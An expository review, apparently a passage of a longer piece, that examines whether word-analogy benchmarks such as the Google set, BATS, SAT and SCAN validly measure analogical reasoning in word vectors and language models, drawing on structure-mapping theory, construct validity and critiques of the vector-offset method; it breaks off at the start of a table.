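# Do word-analogy benchmarks measure analogical reasoning in language models?

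## What a word analogy tests, and what makes a test valid

In *Analogy*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which one system of relations holds across two sets of things, whether or not the things are alike. Its shortest written form is the four-term analogy, A:B::C:D, which reads "A is to B as C is to D". For example, Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan. Tests usually omit the fourth term, and the test-taker must supply it or pick it from a list.

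Early psychological research on analogy consisted largely of questions like "horse is to donkey as wolf is to what?", and the field moved on to longer and richer comparisons only in the 1980s. Computer scientists were using the four-term format by 2003, when Peter Turney and colleagues gathered 374 analogy questions of the kind used in the SAT, an American college admission test. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues tried the format on the word vectors that their program, Word2vec, produced. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Mikolov's group took the vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers later gave the same items to language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to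 predict a missing word or the next one. Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2022) note in *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* that the word-analogy task became a common way to demonstrate analogical reasoning in word vectors. Whether it does demonstrate analogical reasoning depends on what that reasoning consists of and what makes a score evidence of it.

### Relations and resemblances

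The best-known account of analogy is structure-mapping theory, from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). It starts by distinguishing attributes, which describe one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more things (the planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order relations connect whole statements, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve.

Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system pairs the objects of the familiar system (the base) with those of the system being explained (the target). The sun is paired with the nucleus, and a planet with an electron. Here b stands for the objects in the base and t for their partners in the target. Three rules then determine what the hearer carries over from the base to the target.

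- Drop attributes. A(b₁) stays behind.
- Try to keep relations. R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- Among relations, prefer those that a higher-order relation ties together. R′(R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)) becomes R′(R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₃, t₄)).

Gentner calls the third rule the systematicity principle, and it accounts for something that the first two leave unexplained. The sun is more massive than the planet, and it is also hotter. Both statements are relations, and they have the same form. Yet people carry the first across to the atom and leave the second behind. The reason is that mass belongs to a connected system:

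F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)

Here F is the gravitational force, G the gravitational constant, m mass, a acceleration and R the distance between the two bodies. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. An equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of masses in the force term, describes the nucleus and the electron, and temperature appears in neither equation.

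On this account, how closely two things resemble each other is a poor guide to how good the analogy is. In Gentner's arithmetic example, 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner calls a comparison a literal similarity when the two systems share relations and most attributes, such as another star with planets and our solar system. It is an analogy when they share relations but few attributes, and a mere appearance match when they share attributes but not relations, such as a sunflower that looks like the sun. The difference between literal similarity and analogy is a matter of degree.

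Along that scale, psychologists call an analogy near if it links similar subject areas and far if it links dissimilar ones. Planet:sun::electron:nucleus is far. Paris:France::Tokyo:Japan is very near, since Paris and Tokyo are both capitals and France and Japan are both countries, and it is arguably closer to literal similarity than to what Gentner meant by analogy. Gentner conjectured that literal matches come to mind easily but teach little, because they share so many features that nobody can tell which one is important. A test that uses only near analogies has a related problem, because solvers who rely on resemblance will mostly give the same answers as solvers who rely on relations.

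### One analogy, five processes

Accounts differ on how to divide analogical reasoning into parts. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2026 survey for language technology researchers by Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, divides it into five processes and illustrates them with planet:sun::electron:nucleus, where the relation is "orbits".

In this account, analogy starts with retrieval. Someone given only planet:sun must recall a pair with a similar relation, such as electron:nucleus or satellite:Earth. This is hard because people rely on surface resemblance, and the best match may look nothing like the cue. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked participants to argue a case about a scenario that paralleled a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants retrieved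 and used the film, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low.

Every analogy requires mapping. Planet maps to electron because each orbits something, and sun maps to nucleus because each sits at the centre. A reasoner can then add more pairs, such as gravity and electromagnetism. Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard, two other theorists of analogy, proposed that people favour mappings that match items one to one, pair items with somewhat similar meanings, and serve the reasoner's purpose, though none of these is an absolute requirement.

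Often the two systems do not quite match, and the reasoner has to redescribe one or both of them, which is called rerepresentation. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, for example, the number of electrons may differ from the number of planets, so it helps to treat each collection as a single item. Electrons also do not move in ellipses as planets do, so the reasoner keeps the idea of an orbit but ignores its shape.

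Abstraction goes further and removes the particulars. The solar system and the atom both become a "central force system", with empty slots for a central body, an orbiting body and a force. Encoding is how a person stores such a system in memory, and it affects retrieval. Someone who has stored the solar system as "held together by gravity" may well not think of it when considering atoms. Petersen and colleagues therefore warn against reading the five processes as a fixed sequence, since they can run at the same time and depend on one another.

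### What a four-term item leaves to the solver

Whoever writes a four-term item does most of this work for the solver. In planet:sun::electron:?, the writer has already retrieved the second system and paired "planet" with "electron" by putting them in matching positions. The solver must work out the relation in the first pair at the right level of generality ("orbits" rather than "is smaller than"), apply it to "electron", and find the word that completes the second pair. This is a minimal form of mapping, with one relation and one open slot. Finding the right level of generality takes a little abstraction, and loosening a relation that does not quite fit may take some rerepresentation.

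A solver can complete some grammatical analogies without knowing what every word means. Petersen and colleagues show this with try:trying::zoop:?, which anyone who speaks English will complete with "zooping", even though "zoop" means nothing.

Larger analogies can also end up as four-term items. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, explain how to count the items for SCAN, a collection of scientific and metaphorical analogies. A mapping with n pairs of matching parts yields n(n − 1)/2 items, so four pairs give six. In the running example, the three pairs sun and nucleus, planet and electron, and gravity and electromagnetism give three items: sun:planet::nucleus:electron, sun:gravity::nucleus:electromagnetism and planet:gravity::electron:electromagnetism. The content is still that of a far analogy, but the solver sees only one relation at a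 time. A solver could get just two of the three right, and an average over items would not show that the answers fail to form one consistent mapping.

It also matters whether the solver chooses the answer or produces it. Petersen and colleagues observe that producing an answer involves retrieval and choosing one does not. A solver given four options can discard the implausible ones and will be right a quarter of the time by guessing, while a solver given none has to search everything it knows. That search is still less demanding than finding electron:nucleus from planet:sun alone, because the item already supplies the third term. Produced answers are also harder to score, since several words may be more or less right. For sun:planet::nucleus:?, a reader thinking of cells might answer "organelle", and only the first pair suggests that "nucleus" refers to the nucleus of an atom.

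A common way to score produced answers is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks candidate words from most to least likely, each item earns 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, and the experimenter averages over all N items:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

Czinczoll and colleagues put each item into the sentence "If A is like B, then C is like D", have the model predict the last word, and give credit only if the right word is among its top ten answers. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the right word's rank on each item. A model that ranks the right word first on one item, fourth on the next and outside the top ten on a third scores (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. Models that behave quite differently can have the same MRR. A model scores 0.5 if it ranks the right word first on half the items and gets no credit on the rest, but also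 if it ranks the right word second every time.

### When a score counts as evidence

Psychologists faced the general problem long ago with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and the classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute that testers suppose people to have and that test performance should reflect. Analogical reasoning is a construct in this sense. Nobody can observe it directly, and no single outside measure can serve as the final standard, so the tester needs a theory that connects it to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of connections a nomological network. It yields predictions about who should score well, what should raise the score and which other scores should rise with it. The tester may keep interpreting the score in the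 same way if these predictions hold, but must abandon that interpretation if they keep failing.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. Talk of "valid benchmarks" tends to obscure this. The same result on BATS, a large set of four-term items, could justify the conclusion that a model has learned English plurals but not the conclusion that it reasons by analogy. Messick also applies these principles to scores that describe groups, objects and institutions, so it is reasonable to apply them to software. But evidence from human test-takers may not carry over, because a test that tracks reasoning in schoolchildren may track something else in a program trained on a vast amount of text.

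Messick describes two ways an interpretation of test scores can fail. The test may be too narrow for the construct, as a test of only capital cities and plurals would be for analogy in general, or something unrelated to the construct may affect the scores. The second failure includes what Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness, which occurs when a test contains stray clues or when some test-takers already know the material. A music student cannot show skill at sight-reading by playing a piece they have already practised to perfection, and much the same is true of a model completing an analogy that appeared in its training text.

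The weakest evidence that a test is valid is face validity, the appearance of being the right sort of test. Four-term items have plenty of it, since they have the outward form of an analogy. Content validity requires the items to cover the important parts of the construct, which here would mean far analogies as well as near ones, and meanings as well as word endings. Criterion validity requires an outside measure that people already accept. For instance, a tester could ask physics teachers to judge whether the models with the best analogy scores also write the soundest explanations of electric current in terms of flowing water.

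Convergent and discriminant validity concern agreement between tests. If four-term items measure analogical reasoning, models that do well on them should also do well at matching stories with the same plot and different characters. That would be convergent evidence. For discriminant evidence, the scores should agree less closely with those on a quiz about vocabulary and capital cities. This second check is easy to neglect and often more informative, because if analogy scores follow the quiz just as closely as they follow the stories, general knowledge may explain all the results. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, that results should correlate with tests of similar phenomena, and only with those.

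Evidence about how test-takers reach their answers also bears on validity. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a mathematics test: if an observer notices that students make mistakes because they misread the questions, a low score no longer indicates weak mathematics. Messick thought such evidence might be the most illuminating of all, and mentions thinking aloud, eye movements and response times as sources. A cruder method for language models is to replace the first pair in the analogy with an unrelated one. If a model answers "nucleus" to planet:sun::electron:? and gives the same answer after the replacement, it did not need the relation between planet and sun to reach that answer.

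Coaching offers another way to check a test's validity, using a distinction that Cronbach and Meehl take from Gulliksen, an earlier writer on the subject. If coaching raises a pupil's score and the pupil's schoolwork also improves, the rise supports treating the test as a measure of intellect. If the schoolwork stays the same, the pupil has only become better at taking the test, and the rise counts against treating it that way. For a language model, the counterpart of coaching is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specific dataset. The counterpart of better schoolwork is transfer, meaning improvement on material built differently from the training material. An experimenter might fine-tune a model on capitals and plurals and then test it on the analogy between the solar system and the atom. The parallel is imperfect because fine-tuning changes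 the same internal numbers that the model uses for everything else. Disturbing those numbers can make the model worse at other tasks, a risk with no close equivalent for a pupil who crams for an exam.

### Two readings of "genuine"

All of this requires some agreement about what the construct means. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. The phrase "genuine analogical reasoning" can lead to the same disagreement because it has two readings.

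On the first reading, reasoning by analogy means applying a known relation to a new word. The solver already knows the relation "capital of", recognises it in Paris:France, and applies it to Tokyo. There is a decent case for calling this genuine analogical reasoning. Gentner's own 3:6::2:4 is an analogy of exactly this kind, and the solver has to use the first pair to find the answer. The answer for Tokyo is Japan after Paris:France but Japanese after Paris:French, so a solver who ignored the first pair could get both right only by luck.

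The second, more demanding reading is finding correspondences between systems whose similarity is unfamiliar to the solver. The solver isn't told which relation matters or which parts correspond, and has to work out several pairings at once so that they are consistent with each other. Structure-mapping theory is mainly about this kind of reasoning, which is what makes analogy useful to scientists. It is also hard to test. For example, physics textbooks compare the atom to the solar system, so a student or a model that completes planet:sun::electron:? may only be recalling a mapping that someone else worked out.

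Anyone who can build a whole mapping can presumably also apply a single known relation, given the vocabulary, but the reverse does not follow. A high score on four-term items with fresh words, once the experimenter has ruled out answers by mere association, supports the claim that a model can apply single known relations. Concluding that it can also build whole mappings requires assuming that the two skills go together. Fine-tuning experiments and comparisons between tests provide evidence about that assumption.

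## What the standard analogy sets contain

Anyone can check part of a test's content validity by reading the questions. For word analogies, this means judging how much analogical reasoning each question leaves to the solver, and how much the answer depends on something else, such as knowing facts or rare words.

The table lists eight sets that researchers have used to test or train word vectors and language models. Several of the examples come from *RelBERT* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2023), a paper about training a model to represent relations.

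| Set | Origin | Size and relations | Solver's task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2013) | Word lists by Mikolov's group | 19,544 questions, 14 categories | Produce the fourth word | Canada:dollar::Croatia:kuna |
| BATS (2016) | Word lists, reference works and older sets | 98,000 questions, 40 relations | Produce the fourth word | elephant:herd::flower:bouquet |
| SAT (2003) | Mostly US college admission tests | 374 questions, no fixed relations | Choose from 5 pairs | wing:air::flipper:water |
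| U2 | Educational website, ages 9 and up | 252 questions, no fixed relations | Choose from 3 to 5 pairs | hurricane:storm::table:furniture |
| U4 | Same website, five levels of difficulty | 480 questions, no fixed relations | Choose from 3 to 5 pairs | classroom:desk::church:pew |
| SemEval-2012 Task 2 | Judgements by crowd workers | 79 relations in 10 families | Judge how typical a pair is of its relation | diploma:education (representation) |
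| E-KAR (2022) | Chinese civil service exams | 1,655 questions in Chinese, 1,251 in English | Choose from 4 pairs or triples | oxygen:ozone::graphite:diamond |
| SCAN (2022) | Scientific analogies and common metaphors | 449 items from 65 mappings | Produce the fourth word | argument:war::debater:combatant |

### Capitals and word endings

Petersen and colleagues describe the Google set and BATS as probably the best-known English analogy benchmarks. Nine of the Google set's 14 categories concern grammar and five concern meaning. As Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) explain in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, each category starts with 20 to 70 word pairs, and every possible combination of two pairs forms a question. A category with n pairs yields n(n − 1) questions, because any pair can come first and any other second. Twenty pairs yield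 380 questions and seventy yield 4,830, nearly thirteen times as many, so a few large categories can dominate the average.

Two of the five semantic categories in the Google set cover the relation between a country and its capital. They supply 56.7% of the 8,869 semantic questions, so a model that answered only those correctly would still get more than half of the semantic part right. Gladkova and colleagues found only one earlier study that reported results for each category, and its accuracies ranged from 10.53% to 99.41%.

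*How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) suggests that the large number of questions about capitals may have influenced how researchers designed and tuned word vectors. The paper compares the language model ALBERT on BATS with GloVe, a widely used type of word vector. ALBERT did better on almost every relation whose answers were in its vocabulary. GloVe did better on only two, one of which was countries and capitals. This result fits the suggestion but is weak evidence for it, since newspapers and encyclopedias often mention capitals together with their countries, which could also explain GloVe's advantage.

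Gladkova and colleagues built BATS to correct the imbalance. It has four groups of ten relations: inflection (student:students), derivation (life:lifeless), word meaning (sofa:couch, car:engine) and knowledge of the world (Athens:Greece, fox:den). Each relation has 50 pairs, which give 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions, for a total of 98,000. (The 2016 paper gives 99,200, apparently an arithmetic error.) For questions about meaning, several answers often count as correct, so a dog may be a "mammal" or a "canine". The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on BATS, so much of the earlier success had depended on which relations the Google set included.

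Although BATS balances its 40 relations, they still don't cover the full range of analogies. Half of its questions, and 55% of those in the Google set, concern the forms of words. Like the "zoop" example, these can be answered even for an invented verb, because the change from "try" to "trying" is visible in the letters and the solver can copy the ending without lining up two systems of relations. Petersen and colleagues report that in 2022 Chan and colleagues trained a network that read words letter by letter and solved morphological analogies in eight languages almost perfectly.

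Some pairs in BATS, such as wife:wives and argue:argument, do require a little knowledge of English spelling. And a program like Word2vec treats each word as a single unit, without access to its letters, so it can succeed only if adding a given ending also changes how writers use a word in a regular way. Success does show that word vectors capture this regularity, but the regularity is grammatical.

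The remaining questions do require the solver to know what the words mean. Mostly they require factual knowledge, some of which goes out of date. For example, Canada:dollar::Croatia:kuna became outdated in 2023, when Croatia adopted the euro. Each relation is familiar and easy to name, and the second pair is another instance of it. Answering these questions is analogical reasoning in the less demanding sense of applying a known relation to a new word.

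A model's average score on BATS can hide large differences between types of question. In *RelBERT*, Ushio and colleagues tested fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, on a version of BATS with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. FastText correctly answered 88.5% of the questions about word forms, 71.6% of those about world knowledge, and 34.0% of those about word meaning.

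### Questions written for people

Exam questions include wrong answers chosen to tempt people. One SAT question gives the pair wing:air and offers arm:hand, lung:breath, flipper:water, cloud:sky and engine:jet. Ushio and colleagues point out that "used for" is too vague a relation to settle the answer, because a lung is used for breath and an engine for a jet. The solver needs a relation like "the limb that moves an animal through", which only flipper:water fits. These questions therefore test whether a solver can find the right level of generality, which BATS rarely does. However, they still involve a single relation, and the solver only has to recognise the second pair.

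The U2 and U4 questions have the same form and come from one educational website. U2 is for American schoolchildren from about age nine. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) added U4, whose top level matches the GRE, a graduate school admission test. In both sets the questions get harder partly because the words get rarer. A U2 question for nine-year-olds is rock:hard::water:wet, and one for the final year of school is lie:prevaricate::waver:falter. The relation in the harder question is just "means the same as", so the question is difficult only for people who don't know the word "prevaricate".

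SemEval-2012 Task 2, which comes from a research competition, lists word pairs for each of 79 narrow relations and uses crowd workers' judgements to score how typical each pair is. Tragedy:tears and fright:scream, for example, are listed under "cause and purpose". The scores treat a relation as a matter of degree, which is closer to how people use relations than a single right answer would be. But a solver can rate tragedy:tears without comparing two systems. Gladkova and colleagues drew on this material for the word-meaning part of BATS, so the two sets are not independent.

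Of the exam sets, E-KAR comes closest to testing the matching of systems. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) built it from questions in China's civil service exams, leaving out those about mathematics, word forms and sounds. For the English version, they also dropped or rewrote questions that depend on Chinese idioms or culture. About 40% of the English questions have three terms instead of two, so the solver has to keep several relations consistent at once. In tea:teapot:teacup, for example, both vessels hold tea, but the tea moves only from the pot to the cup. An option about passengers, a bus and a taxi fails because passengers can transfer in either direction.

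Three students who answered a sample of 100 questions in each language averaged 77.8%. The best model that Chen and colleagues trained scored 50.1% in Chinese and 46.7% in English, compared with 25% for guessing. fastText scored 28.2% on the English questions and 96.6% on a four-option version of the Google set.

### Whole mappings in SCAN

Czinczoll and colleagues designed SCAN around mappings between whole subjects. Twenty of its 65 mappings, ten scientific analogies and ten metaphors, come from a 2008 paper by Peter Turney. Czinczoll's group added two scientific analogies and 43 metaphors. They drew the new metaphors from work on conceptual metaphor, the theory that people understand many subjects in terms of others, such as arguments in terms of war. The theory is associated with the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. The sources included the *Master Metaphor List*,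 which Lakoff and colleagues compiled in 1991, and studies of metaphor in politics.

Three metaphor experts then worked out the correspondences. They began by identifying the frame of each subject, meaning the participants, actions and things that typically belong to it, and then matched the elements of one frame to those of the other. For argument and war they arrived at five matches:

- debater and combatant
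- topic and battleground
- claim and position
- criticize and attack
- rhetoric and maneuver

To turn this into test items, Czinczoll and colleagues put the two subjects in the first pair and one match in the second. The first match gives argument:war::debater:?, with "combatant" as the answer, and the topic gives argument:war::topic:?, with "battleground". The mapping thus yields five items, and the 65 mappings together yield 449, or about seven each. (The formula n(n − 1)/2 in the previous section belongs to a later version by Petersen and van der Plas, who built their items differently.)

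In these items, the first pair links two different subjects, as in argument:war::debater:?. No relation within a single subject connects argument and war, whereas a relation within geography connects France and Paris in France:Paris::Germany:Berlin, a typical BATS question. From argument:war, the solver learns only that the two subjects correspond, and must then work out what role a debater plays in an argument and who plays that role in a war.

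Czinczoll and colleagues also point out that France and Paris often appear near each other in text, whereas "debater" and "combatant" seldom do, so association helps less with the second pair. The things within one subject are also more varied in SCAN. A debater and a topic are quite unlike each other, while France and Germany are both countries. Further training on BATS lowered models' scores on SCAN.

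But word order may account for some of SCAN's difficulty. Swapping the middle terms gives argument:debater::war:combatant, where each pair stays within one subject. The traditional logic of analogy treats the two orders as equivalent, but language models may not. In 2021 tests on other sets, Ushio and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they rearranged the words to mix the two pairs, as SCAN does.

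The question format can change whether word-vector methods or language models look better on SCAN. In the original format, GloVe, a word-vector method, did worse than all three language models that Czinczoll and colleagues tested. *RelBERT*, by Ushio and colleagues, turned the same mappings into multiple-choice questions with about 74 options each, using pairs that stay within one subject. In that format fastText, another word-vector method, scored 21.7% and beat every language model in the comparison except the ones that team had specially trained on relations. The programs differed as well as the format, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a reason not to treat "performance on SCAN" as a single measure.

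SCAN is also limited as a test of whether models can find unfamiliar correspondences. English speakers already talk of attacking a claim and defending a position, so a model could have learned much of the argument/war mapping from ordinary usage. Another mapping, between computer code and viruses, pairs "malware" with "virus", long an everyday name for malware. Other answers depend on cultural assumptions. One item pairs governor with father on the grounds that a government is like a household, and Czinczoll and colleagues themselves call the gender roles in such items antiquated. Still, SCAN is the only one of the eight sets built from whole mappings between distant subjects.

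### Harder reasoning, harder words or easier options

The 2021 study by Ushio and colleagues compared scores across five of these sets. They converted the Google set and BATS to the same multiple-choice format as the exam questions, then tested three language models (BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa) and three kinds of word vector. The table shows the best accuracy on each set, in percent. It also shows the accuracy expected from guessing and the accuracy of a rule that ignores the question and picks the answer whose two words are most strongly associated in Wikipedia.

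| Set | Guessing | Most associated pair | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25.0 | 57.4 | 96.6 (fastText) |
| BATS | 25.0 | 42.7 | 81.2 (GPT-2) |
| SAT | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.7 (GPT-2) |
| U2 | 23.6 | 32.9 | 58.3 (RoBERTa) |
| U4 | 24.2 | 39.1 | 57.4 (RoBERTa) |

The best results on the exam sets were all under 60% and required careful tuning. With default settings, GPT-2 got 35.9% on the SAT questions.

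The models may have done worse on the exam questions because those questions require more reasoning, which the models lacked, or because they use rare words. Ushio and colleagues found that questions that are harder for people were broadly harder for the models too. The hardest questions had either more abstract relations, as in witness:testimony::generator:electricity, where every word is ordinary, or obscure words, as in grouch:cantankerous::palace:ornate.

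Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa also made mistakes on the easiest U2 questions, with words that any nine-year-old knows. Given poor:money, it chose hungry:water over tired:energy, and given wrench:tool, it chose tree:forest over carrot:vegetable. In the first case it seems to have treated water as close enough to food, and in the second it confused "is a kind of" with "is part of". But RoBERTa made only six such mistakes, and Ushio and colleagues considered three of them reasonable answers, even though they didn't match the answer key.

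E-KAR provides a more direct test, because Chen and colleagues ran a version in which the solver also received a written explanation of how the terms in the question are related. The explanation raised their best model's accuracy by only about four points in English and five in Chinese, while the students rose from 77.8% to 83.3%. It should have helped the model much more if working out the relation had been the main obstacle. The model also did badly on ordinary relations such as "is a" and "part of", which Chen and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge of the world. These results suggest that much of the difficulty lay in knowing enough about the options to check them. They don't rule out weak reasoning, though, because the model was small and may have made poor use of the explanation.

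The wrong answers also affect scores. For a question about Paris and France, Ushio and colleagues generated options like Rome:Oslo (two cities), Germany:Canada (two countries) and Argentina:peso (a different relation). Apart from the right answer, only Argentina:peso is an obviously related pair, which is why choosing the most associated pair gets 57.4% on the Google set. On the SAT questions, where the wrong options are usually related pairs too, the same rule does barely better than guessing. None of the five sets varies the relation while holding the vocabulary and the wrong answers constant, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from each factor. Jones and colleagues later built a set that varies how tempting the wrong answers are.

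### Where scores stand now

The figures from 2021 are out of date. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 79.6% on the SAT questions, according to Ushio and colleagues in *RelBERT*, but it got 62.5% when the instructions were worded slightly differently. Wording alone changed the score by 17 points, so any single score should be read with caution. Petersen and colleagues cite another 2023 study, by Yuan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 equalled or surpassed people on some sets of both grammatical and semantic analogies.

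In their survey of May 2026, Petersen and colleagues conclude that some models solve grammatical analogies almost perfectly, but that other kinds remain unsolved. They add that high scores on public sets are hard to interpret because the questions may have been in the models' training data. The experiments they review mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better on semantic analogies than the survey reports, and the SAT questions in particular may no longer be difficult.

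BATS is still used to compare word vectors, including those from large language models. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) reports BATS results under several scoring methods. One of these, SimilarToB, picks the word most similar to the second word of the question, without computing a relation.

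## How scores from word-vector arithmetic were taken apart

A rule that ignores the relation in an analogy, such as SimilarToB, is a good control. If it scores nearly as well as a method designed to use the relation, the relation probably contributed little to that method's score. Between 2014 and 2020, several researchers applied this reasoning to the best-known method for answering analogies with word vectors, which produced "queen" from "king", "man" and "woman".

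### The vector offset method

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, assumed that if two pairs of words have the same relation, the words in each pair differ by about the same vector. They called this difference an offset. To answer A:B::C:?, their method takes the offset of the first pair, B − A, and adds it to C:

y = B − A + C

There is rarely a word at exactly that point, so the method returns the word w whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y:

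cos(w, y) = (w · y) / (|w| × |y|)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mikolov and colleagues first scaled all word vectors to length 1. Their vectors came from a network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The method correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions such as good:better::rough:?, compared with a small fraction of 1% for guessing.

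Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, gave the method its usual name, 3CosAdd, and showed that it amounts to adding and subtracting three similarities. The length of y is the same for every candidate, so only w · y affects the ranking, and for vectors of length 1

w · (B − A + C) = cos(w, B) − cos(w, A) + cos(w, C)

The method therefore looks for a word that is similar to B and C but not to A. A word can get a high score on this sum just by being very close to C.

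A more obvious problem with the formula is that the word closest to y may be one of the three words in the question, so the usual programs remove A, B and C from the candidates. Several papers mention this rule, but Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) thought few people in the field knew about it, and reactions to a first version of their paper, *Fair is Better than Sensational*, confirmed this.

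### A worked example

Suppose each word vector has only two numbers and, to keep the arithmetic simple, is not scaled to length 1. For the item man:woman::king:?, y = woman − man + king = (0.2, 1.0) − (0.3, 0.9) + (0.9, 0.3) = (0.8, 0.4).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with y | Cosine with king |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| queen | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.970 | 0.926 |
| man | (0.3, 0.9) | 0.707 | 0.600 |
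| woman | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.614 | 0.496 |

The word closest to y is "king", so the program returns "queen" only because it has removed "king" from the candidates. "Queen" is also the nearest remaining word to "king" itself, so looking up the nearest neighbour of "king", without using man:woman, would have given the same answer.

Suppose we add "prince", with the vector (0.95, 0.1). Its cosine with "king" is 0.977, so the nearest-neighbour program now answers "prince". Its cosine with y is only 0.936, so the offset method still answers "queen", and this time the first pair made the difference. A correct answer looks the same whether or not the first pair mattered, so the only way to find out how often it matters is to run both programs on many questions.

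### Answering without the first pair

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, compared the offset method with baselines on the Google set. One baseline returned the nearest neighbour of C. Another ignored A and returned the word closest to B + C. A third subtracted the offset from C instead of adding it. Like the offset method, all of them excluded the words in the question as possible answers.

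Linzen made three sets of vectors by running Word2vec on web pages and Wikipedia. The sets differed mainly in how many words on each side of a word counted as its context. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the baseline figures calculated from the margins Linzen reports.

| Context on each side | Offset method | B and C only | C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 words | 60 | 31 | 24 |
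| 10 words | 58 | 32 | 25 |

The full method beat the baselines in every category, so the first pair contributed to the score, but the size of its contribution varied widely. For plurals (banana:bananas), the nearest neighbour of C was the right answer 70% of the time, and even the baseline that moved in the wrong direction scored 45%. A high score on plurals therefore mostly means that a noun's singular and plural have similar vectors. The baselines did poorly on superlatives (bad:worst), so success there is better evidence of a consistent offset.

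The vectors with two words of context had the lowest total score but gained the most from the full method. A researcher choosing vectors by total score would have rejected the ones with the most evidence of consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions, so that debug:debugging::scream:? became debugging:debug::screaming:?. The reversed question uses the same offset with its sign changed, so accuracy should have stayed the same if the test measured only the consistency of offsets. Instead, it fell by 11 percentage points on average. The largest drop, from 69% to 17%, was for American cities and their states. A state has many cities and only one counts as correct, which could explain that drop. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, even though each country has one capital. The offset method tended to lose the most accuracy in the same categories as the nearest-neighbour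 baseline (a correlation of 0.72), which suggests that both depended on which words happened to lie near the third word in the question.

### Near answers and far answers

If the method relies on closeness, its accuracy should fall as the distance between C and the right answer, D, grows. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, tested this on BATS with pretrained GloVe and Word2vec vectors, sorting the questions by the cosine similarity of C and D. With GloVe, accuracy was 1.3% for similarities below 0.1, 17.3% for those between 0.4 and 0.5, and 85.5% for those between 0.8 and 0.9. Word2vec showed the same trend.

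This result suggests that closeness causes the success but doesn't show it by itself, because the pairs with the most similar vectors tend to be inflections such as student:students, and inflection may also be where offsets are most regular. In another example, Rogers and colleagues kept C as "marry" and D as "remarry", which held closeness constant, and tried ten different first pairs, each a verb with and without "re-". Any change in the answer therefore had to come from the first pair. Only apply:reapply produced "remarry". Acquire:reacquire gave "fiancée", appear:reappear gave "marries" and discover:rediscover gave "marrying". The ten offsets weren't alike enough to lead to the same word, even for a rule as simple as adding "re-".

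The test can also make vectors look worse than they are. Rogers and colleagues compared 3CosAdd with LRCos, a method that learns from example pairs what kind of word the answer should be, then looks for a word of that kind near C. For "king", it would look for the closest word that belongs with "woman", "sister" and "wife". LRCos answered 44.3% of the BATS questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for 3CosAdd. LRCos had more examples to work from, so the comparison wasn't even, but the vectors clearly held information that the arithmetic missed. LRCos also did much better when C and D were close.

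Some of the errors come from flaws in the questions. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the 2013 paper that introduced the Google set, accepted only the exact expected word, so synonyms counted as mistakes. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (2017) lists having a single right answer among three assumptions that real data violate. The others are that the two pairs have the same relations and no others, and that the first pair gives enough information to identify the answer. In trout:river::lion:?, an example from Rogers and colleagues, the first pair doesn't determine whether the answer is "den" or "savanna".

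### What happens without the exclusion rule

The most dramatic results came from letting the programs return any word, including those in the question. In Linzen's test the method then returned C 93% of the time and B 5% of the time. Other researchers found similar collapses:

| Study | Vectors and test | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
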